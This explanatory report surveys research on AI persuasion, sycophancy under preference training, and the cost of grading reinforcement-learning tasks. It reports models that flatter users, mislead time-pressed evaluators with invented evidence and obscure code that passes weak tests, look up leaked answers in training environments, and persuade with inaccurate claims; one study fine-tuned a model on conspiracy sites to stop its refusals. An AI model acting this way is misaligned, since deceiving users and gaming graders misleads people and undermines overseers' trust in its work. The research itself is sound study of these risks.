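When o3 had to find out the program's preferences, it asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 versus 6.1 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). With role-playing people, it asked a question in fewer than half of the games on average and still won 51% of the games. People who used their own values chose o3's proposal in 66% of games. The researchers calculated that the program, given the same facts, would have chosen it in only 12% of those games.

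People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered information about what they wanted. They may also have sometimes accepted the persuader's proposal because they had nothing to lose, and in some conversations o3 seemed to try to change what they valued. These results are good evidence that a model can persuade people without first working out what they think. They don't show that o3 was better than people at persuading human targets whose views were hidden, since neither difference was statistically significant. The samples were also small. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their values.

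When o3 had the relevant information, it chose what to reveal far better than people did, so the results don't show that it couldn't reason about the target at all. It was weak at getting that information. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect general trouble with planning over several steps, or with a conversation partner that volunteers nothing. Newer models may also do better than o3, which came out in April 2025. But an earlier model had a similar weakness in ordinary persuasion. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader, while the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the participant.

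### How much models adapt to the reader

Information about the reader has made models only a little more persuasive in large experiments, although it should help considerably if models persuade mainly by adapting to each reader. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026), for example, reports that highly customized messages worked no better than a single basic argument. But Dönmez and Falenska cite a study that found the opposite for messages written by ChatGPT. A small benefit also doesn't prove that reader modeling is useless, because a list of demographic details may add little to what a model can infer from the conversation.

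Models also adapt their style less than one might expect. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users with 15 response styles, from argumentative to emotional. The models used much the same mix of persuasive techniques with every style, and appeals to logic were always the most common. Emotional users received more encouragement, but the topic made a larger difference than the user's style. Language models also played the users, so real people might draw out more variety.

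Dönmez and Falenska found that three older models partly adapted their replies to the original post, tending to match its social intent, such as offering support or expressing conflict. But nearly all of the replies also expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". In 83% of cases, crowd workers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind than a successful human comment, though nobody asked the posters themselves. These expressions of trust may be effective, but they suit almost everyone, so using them doesn't require knowing much about the reader.

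### When readers argue back less

Part of AI's advantage may come from how readers behave. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position. Participants who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

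Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. Trying to persuade it therefore seemed pointless, and people who don't defend a position may give it up more easily. This explanation doesn't require the model to be good at reading people.

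The effect may depend on the subject. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not participants recognized their partner as AI. It is also unclear how far Tomaino's account applies to the experiments with debaters and canvassers, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whom they were talking to. But a 294-word reply that arrived in under a second might have revealed that the partner was an AI. When the researchers slowed the AI down, it became less persuasive, possibly in part because participants no longer recognized it as AI.

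### Why text teaches less about the consequences of actions

The training loss treats human reactions and physical consequences alike, and models learn about consequences that appear in text. Andreas describes a study of two models that read text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. Probes recovered the state of objects with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. When the researchers edited the model's representation of a full beaker to represent an empty one, the model stopped producing instructions to pour it out.

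Text records reactions to arguments far more completely than it records the results of actions. An argument and its reply are both text, and they often appear on the same page. When a programmer runs a command, the computer's response usually appears only on the programmer's screen, which is one reason records of actions and their results are scarce. Human reactions are also easier to generalize from. Thousands of people have answered similar arguments about taxes or diets, but there may be no record of how a company's private software responds to a particular change.

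Published text leaves out much of the work of persuasion, such as the persuader's private guesses about the reader, just as it leaves out much of the work of repairing software. A model trained on such text should therefore be weak at finding out what it doesn't know and planning around it, whether it is dealing with a person or a program. o3's failure against the uncooperative target fits this prediction, though one game is limited evidence. Most people volunteer their views or respond to a generic argument, so this weakness matters much less in persuasion than in autonomous work, where a model has to find out for itself what is wrong with a faulty program.

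## Does training on human approval make models more persuasive?

Training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, but experiments so far don't show that it makes models better at changing people's opinions. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and those answers don't change their minds. Researchers have made models more persuasive by training them directly for persuasion, which is different from ordinary assistant training.

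### The mathematics of preference optimization

Preference optimization starts with a rater who reads a prompt x and picks one of two answers, y and y′. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that each answer has a score r and that the rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one three points ahead wins 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model therefore learns any feature that predicts which answer people choose, including features the raters would be embarrassed to have rewarded.

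The language model then trains to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to be maximized as

average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. KL is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. Without this penalty, the model could drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. A larger β weakens the penalty. The ideal solution is

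π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If the starting model never agreed, its rate would stay at zero. In this idealized form, preference optimization only makes answers that the model could already write more or less common.

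Direct preference optimization solves the same formula for r, which gives (1/β) × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for both answers and so cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can therefore fit the language model's probabilities directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

### When raters can't check the answer

None of these formulas has a term for truth, so an answer's truth affects the result only if raters notice it. When raters can't check an answer, they have to go by how convincing it is, so a wrong answer earns the same score as an equally convincing right one.

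Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes models more persuasive. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs to solve algorithmic problems. People judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the reading task had three minutes per question. The ten programming students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

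| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

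The outputs were barely more correct after training. With the first reward model, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing randomly between two answers.

The original reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often poor, and sometimes supported one choice but concluded with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

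The programming reward came from two simple tests, because there were too few human ratings to train on. The researchers chose these tests because students in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way. This part of the experiment therefore shows that a weak automatic check can have the same effect as a weak human one. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

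These results are the most direct evidence that training can reward persuasion more than competence, because the same training made the models more convincing but hardly any more correct. However, the models were small (about 7 billion parameters) and the evaluators were short of time. The evaluators also had no earlier opinion to defend, and convincing someone about a passage they have had three minutes to read is probably much easier than changing their mind about immigration.

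### Winning approval by agreeing

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which requires no persuasion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found this behavior in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, and they often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

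To find out whether human preferences were responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 labeled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of preference. But no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. When the researchers optimized answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

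Shapira and colleagues help explain these mixed results. In their analysis, light training increases agreement with a false belief when answers that agree earn higher rewards, on average, than answers that correct it. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and its average reward can still be lower, because the average depends on log-odds. An agreeing answer that 60% of raters prefer to a correction contributes +0.41, while one that only 1% prefer contributes −4.6, which cancels out eleven answers of the first kind. Under heavy training, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate.

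They then measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each question in which a user hinted at or insisted on a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher on about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and choosing from more answers increased it further. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer. These reward models therefore favored correction on most questions, but a bias toward agreement on a third of them is still a serious fault.

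OpenAI encountered the problem in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update's changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company released it because users in trials had rated it well.

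The incident shows that users' approval can rise as a model gets worse. The cause is hard to isolate because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. The incident is also weak evidence about persuasion, because the model was encouraging feelings and views that users already had.

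### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of a model's sycophancy is already present before preference optimization. The researchers ran three tests on three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures how often its advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

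| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
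| Spares the user in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference optimization raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increases came earlier in training, on the advice test. In OLMo 3, the final training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, added another 11.7 points on the opinion test, more than preference optimization had, even though flattery can't help a model pass an automatic check.

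Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a pattern of activity inside each model that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers. In the preference data, the preferred answers showed more of this pattern than the rejected ones, so preference training selects for it. But the supervised fine-tuning examples showed about as much of it on average, and the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many of these as preference examples.

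Human approval may still have contributed to these results. Other language models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already been through preference optimization. A small model could therefore learn to agree with users from a teacher model that human raters had rewarded for agreeing. Researchers also disagree about how readily pretrained models give in to users. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models from five families and found that pretrained models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, whereas every post-trained model dropped answers under the same pressure. Pretrained models often produce malformed replies in conversation, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

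Preference optimization can sharply increase sycophancy even when no human has rewarded it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions the models had answered correctly. OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimization. The rise was much larger than Yang and colleagues found in the same model, probably because the tests used different questions and kinds of pressure.

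For half of the pairs in OLMo 3's preference data, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer, with no rater involved. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to users. The data contained no examples of a model wrongly giving in, but the trained model learned to do it. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs with the labels reversed, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the original increase, so the contrast between the two answers mattered.

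Direct preference optimization helps explain this because it rewards whatever makes an answer more likely to be written by the preferred writer than by the rejected one, including traits that no single answer reveals. Across 15 further training runs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Preference optimization slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose developers drew answers from many models and had one of OpenAI's GPT models judge them. Sycophancy evidently depends more on which data is used than on whether the model is trained on preferences.

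### Training models to persuade

If rewarding approval makes models agree with users, rewarding changed opinions should make them more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade the participant.

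The researchers tried two kinds of training for persuasion. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. For the second, they used 56,283 other conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Selecting replies this way made high-scoring ones more common, much as preference optimization does, but left the language model itself unchanged.

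Hackenburg and colleagues report that persuasion training increased models' persuasive effect by as much as 51%. In two open Llama models, using a reward model to select replies added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.3, which was not statistically significant. Selecting replies this way raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

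Using a reward model to select replies added only 0.6 points to the commercial models' effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' replies are more consistent, so the reward model has less to choose from. The models' ordinary training may already have made good arguments common, but the small gain could also mean that the reward model was poor at telling strong replies apart.

Instructions mattered about as much as training. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience. Personalization added only 0.4 points, whether the model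 received personal details in its instructions or through training.

The number of facts seems to explain much of this pattern. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and fact density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions. It explains the reward model's success less well. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models, which at 0.3 points each would account for about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain. Unless claims selected this way are far more persuasive than average, the reward model must also have been choosing replies that were more persuasive in other ways.

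Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting responses with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points without making them more persuasive. But false claims don't seem to have caused the gains in persuasion. When the largest Llama was told to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts probably just makes more mistakes.

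Combining the most effective model, instruction, training and personalization gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. In these conditions, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The reward model tracked whether people had changed their minds, not whether they liked the reply, so the experiment shows the effect of training for persuasion and doesn't establish that rewarding approval has the same effect.

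### A smaller study with the opposite pattern

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that supervised fine-tuning made a model more persuasive but preference optimization did not. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, mainly so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments and applied a variant of direct preference optimization to pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. The 835 American participants each read texts on ten political issues, which were either neutral or written by GPT-4 or by the model after one of the three training stages.

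| Source of the texts | Average change on the study's rating scale |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| Llama after preference optimization | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the shift by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimization added 0.03. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of preference optimization runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so it could have added nothing or most of what fine-tuning added.

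Other problems also make the null result weak evidence. Both stages used the same set of arguments, so the model had little new to learn in the second. The researchers had not preregistered the study, and participants read fixed texts instead of conversing. GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, although it had personal details about each reader and was told to persuade them. Larger experiments have found clear effects from similar models, which casts doubt on how well this one could detect persuasion. The preference pairs also ranked arguments by how far they had shifted readers' opinions, so this study didn't test a reward for approval either.

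Supervised fine-tuning may have worked here and not in the *Science* study because the models started from different points. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that had already trained on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues began with one that had just trained on conspiracy websites, and good examples may have helped it mainly by teaching it to write a proper argument again. If so, examples can bring a model that argues poorly up to competence, but further improvement requires feedback on which of its arguments work.

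### Persuasion by ordinary assistants

Ordinary assistants use persuasion techniques even when nobody asks them to. In their simulated conversations, Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one of 40 techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, compared with 63.4% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Models appealed to logic in 68.9% of replies, while people did so in 22.6% of comments. People relied more than models did on negative emotions and personal experience.

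The list is very broad, however. It includes encouragement and logical argument, so a reply that gives a reason for its advice counts as persuasive. Another language model labeled the replies, and nobody measured whether they changed any reader's mind, so the audit is better evidence about the models' style than about their skill. When told explicitly to persuade, the models appealed to logic a little more often, in 77.4% of replies, and largely stopped inviting the user to reflect. Their default style therefore uses argument almost as often as their persuasive style, but is gentler.

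Preference optimization could have produced that style, since raters may like answers that give reasons. The audit covered only finished models, so it can't establish this. The five models did differ from one another, which the researchers attribute to differences in training. For example, Qwen3 offered more encouragement and affirmation, while Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence.

The best evidence that ordinary training affects persuasion comes from two versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* study. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's post-training. By their estimates, making a model 100 times larger would add only 3.2 points. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower. The March version came a month before the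 sycophantic update, so that update can't have caused these differences.

OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the two versions. Heavier training on approval could explain why the model became more persuasive and less accurate, but so could a change that made its answers longer and added more facts to them. Models with only supervised fine-tuning had already been as persuasive as human-written political messages, so approval training isn't necessary for a basic level of persuasion. No one has yet measured whether it adds to that level. Researchers could test this by having people talk with the public versions of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 from before and after preference optimization, and comparing how far each version changes their minds.

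## Is persuasion cheaper to grade than a long task?

Persuasion is cheaper to grade than an open-ended project, but more expensive to grade than a programming task with automatic tests. A researcher can ask people what they think right after a ten-minute chat, but it may take years to learn whether an agent chose a good research direction. A program can test a code repair in seconds. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, so developers can most easily train the skills that are cheap to score.

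### Where the argument comes from

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the argument with a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behavior and search for a message that the model predicts will win him over. Both methods suit any goal whose results can be measured easily and soon. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because nobody can quickly score the attempts, so the adviser has to understand why the advice is good. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two tasks, since it can try a huge number of strategies.

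His example compares persuading with informing, both of which happen in conversation. Barnes compares persuasion directly with long tasks in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, and skilled humans provide examples to imitate. The listener's replies give some indication of how well the attempt is going. Barnes argues that training a system to persuade would be much easier than training one to act in the world for days or years, even if the training score were the listener's opinion several days later.

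Feedback is also easy to buy. Advertisers already show different versions of an ad to different people and compare the results, and a developer could pay people to chat with a model and report their opinions. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute chats.

Barnes then estimated the chance that about $100 million of effort, on top of general progress in AI, could produce each of three persuasive systems at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. She gave 15% to a system that about half of people would come to trust above other sources, despite being warned that it might be lying. She gave 30% each to a companion that forms an emotional bond over months and influences opinions as a charismatic partner would, and to an assistant that people rely on to filter their information. She called these "very made-up numbers". The chat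 experiments of 2026 don't test her estimates, because they measured shifts on a rating scale and all three systems involve trust or attachment.

She also had doubts about the argument. People probably evolved some resistance to manipulation, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, which suggests that brief exposure to persuasion rarely changes political loyalties. An opinion given right after a chat is also a poor training score, because people may not say what they really believe and the effect may not last. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect had indeed disappeared months later.

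### Whether skills transfer from short tasks

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, challenged Christiano's claim that machine learning would favor easily measured goals. He argued that developers can't use trial and error on tasks whose results take years to appear, so they will train models to reason well on tasks with quick feedback and then have them apply that reasoning to longer ones. People do something similar when they follow spoken instructions in an unfamiliar job. A system that understood the world well enough to do this would have little reason to prefer goals that are easy to measure.

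Christiano agreed that this was the key point and that his essay had glossed over it. He replied that a trained system may understand what it is doing, but its developers still choose it by trial and error, and they can't select for a quality they can't measure. He thought skills could plausibly transfer from short tasks to long ones, but he saw no reason to assume they would also transfer from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones.

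The two disagreed less about persuasion. Ngo himself thought manipulation well suited to narrow training, because many people can give detailed feedback and each attempt depends little on the rest of the world. Human psychology also changes slowly, so old data stays useful.

Agents' record since then partly supports both. Their time horizons have grown quickly although few training tasks can have lasted for days, which suggests that skills transfer to longer work. But models remain weaker at designing experiments and judging arguments, where success is hard to measure however long the task is.

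### One score for a long attempt

An agent may take hundreds of actions before a test passes or fails, and training has to use that one result to adjust all of them. Suppose an agent reads the right files and finds the bug, then ruins the fix with a typo. The simplest kind of training makes every action in the failed attempt less likely, including the good ones. It can separate good actions from bad only by comparing many attempts, and the model has to write a lot of text for each one.

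Toby Ord estimated how little a model can learn this way in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He measured information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits, since the model can already partly predict it. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most 1 bit, however long the attempt.

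Ord used 10,000 tokens as the typical length of an attempt by an early reasoning model. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 needed about a million tokens for tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. At a million tokens per attempt, pretraining provides roughly three million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning does.

An attempt provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast gives the general formula for a model with pass rate p:

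information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 0.47 bits of information at a pass rate of 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. When the model almost always fails, another failure provides almost no information, and the rare successes produce large, erratic changes to the model that make training less stable. Attempts that almost always succeed also provide little information, so it takes many attempts to turn a fairly reliable agent into a very reliable one.

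These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. Ord points out that much of the information in web text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while knowing whether a task succeeded is almost always useful. Graders can also give partial credit. Other methods estimate an attempt's chance of success before it ends, or reward good early steps in an attempt that later fails. But the Dwarkesh Podcast essay cites DeepSeek's report that it was hard to get such intermediate scores to work for language models.

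In a related paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model: more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. Matching the gain from 100 times as much computation when answering typically took 10,000 times as much training computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that such estimates rest on little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Ord's ratios are therefore better evidence about why long tasks were hard to train on at first than about how much computation that training takes now.

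A persuasive conversation also gets a single score for several replies, but those replies total only a few thousand tokens. If information per token were all that mattered, persuasion would take much less compute to train than a long task.

### What training tasks cost

Before an agent can practice, someone has to build an environment (the software the agent acts in), tasks, and a grader for each task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI and found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, though this is rare. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that copies of websites, where agents practice clicking and filling in forms, cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

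Running the attempts costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Each attempt then costs $7.50, all 64 cost $480, and reusing the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. A developer running its own model would pay less than list price, and Mechanize sells training tasks, so it benefits if customers decide not to economize on them. Developers also need infrastructure to run the attempts. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pesut and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of providing it and argues that small savings on each attempt add up over a training run.

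Automation could make environments far cheaper. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites AutoEnv, a system in which language models write new environments for about $4 each. But price is a poor guide to quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies on the market were too buggy to be useful, and several interviewees said the hardest part of expanding production was maintaining quality.

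The most important requirement was that a high score should mean the agent did the task. Automatic checks often fail to meet it. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments released by the Chinese company Xiaomi had leaks in the project's version history. An agent that can read an answer there may learn to look it up instead of solving the problem. Tests can also be wrong in other ways. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) that OpenAI stopped using the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and that 59.4% of 138 tasks checked had substantial problems. The checked tasks may not be typical of the whole set, but even a popular benchmark evidently needed more checking than it had received.

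Recorded human work is also expensive. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete recording of a work task. By comparison, Barnes's ten-minute chat costs $3.33.

Developers could easily have afforded Barnes's 30 million chats. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. About 91% of this came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. This one supplier's contractors therefore received about $400 million in six months, four times Barnes's budget. If developers haven't trained models on tens of millions of persuasive conversations, lack of money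 is unlikely to be the reason.

### How noisy a persuasion score is

Attitude ratings vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the persuader, so researchers have to average over many people to tell which of two models is more persuasive. The number of conversations needed for each model is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rating changes and d is the difference between the models. The constant 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 20 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 250 conversations per model. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 6,300, because a difference one-fifth the size requires 25 times as many conversations.

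A unit test, which checks whether a piece of code gives the right output, costs almost nothing to run and normally gives the same result every time. Even if the test is bad, repeating it 6,300 times wouldn't make it more accurate.

The noise also limits what a model can learn from one conversation. Suppose a model's conversations truly differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 5 points, and other influences on the ratings have a standard deviation of 20. If both follow a bell curve, the information in one rating about how persuasive the conversation was is

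½ × log₂(1 + 5² / 20²) = 0.04 bits

A coding attempt with a 50% chance of success provides one bit of information, about 23 times as much as a persuasion chat. At $3.33 per chat, a bit of information about persuasion costs around $76. On Mechanize's figures, each coding attempt costs $7.50, and spreading the price of a $200 to $2,000 task over its 320 attempts adds 60 cents to $6. A bit of information about coding therefore costs $8 to $14, even though each attempt uses half a million tokens.

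The comparison reverses when the agent's pass rate falls below roughly 1% to 3%, where a coding attempt costs more per bit of information than a persuasive conversation. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The cost calculation depends on rough assumptions, and a bit about persuasion can't replace a bit about programming, but it does show that grading costs depend on how good the model already is. Early agents failed at nearly every long task, so even a perfect test could teach them very little, while a persuasive conversation always produced a rating.

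Developers can work around low pass rates by starting with easier tasks. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model never solves with others that it solves 5% or 30% of the time. As the model improves, some of the tasks it never solved become learnable, and developers can drop the tasks it now solves about 70% of the time. This is close to what Ngo expected, but the gains may not carry over to other tasks. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning improves models greatly on the tasks they practice and much less on others, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that training on mathematics didn't transfer well to other skills.

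### Three levels of grading

The cost of grading depends more on how graders can measure success than on whether the task involves persuasion or independent work. Automatic checks are usually the cheapest, followed by short human judgments and then by tracking real-world outcomes over a long period.

| How someone measures success | Persuasion | Autonomous work |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | None that directly measures a person's opinion | Whether repaired code passes its tests |
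| Short human judgment | A person's rating after a chat | An expert's opinion of a short report |
| Long real-world outcome | A person's opinion or behavior months later | Whether a research direction proved worthwhile |

Lasting persuasion takes many more conversations and much more time to grade than immediate persuasion. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained. If all effects faded that much, a 5-point difference between two models would shrink to about 0.7 points. Detecting it would take about 11,600 conversations per model instead of 250, and the researchers would have to wait months for the answers.

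Short human judgments can also reward errors that are convincing enough to fool the judge. An expert who spends ten minutes reading an agent's report on its autonomous work may miss a flaw that would take a day to find. Reviewing the work more carefully improves the judgment but loses much of the savings from a short review.

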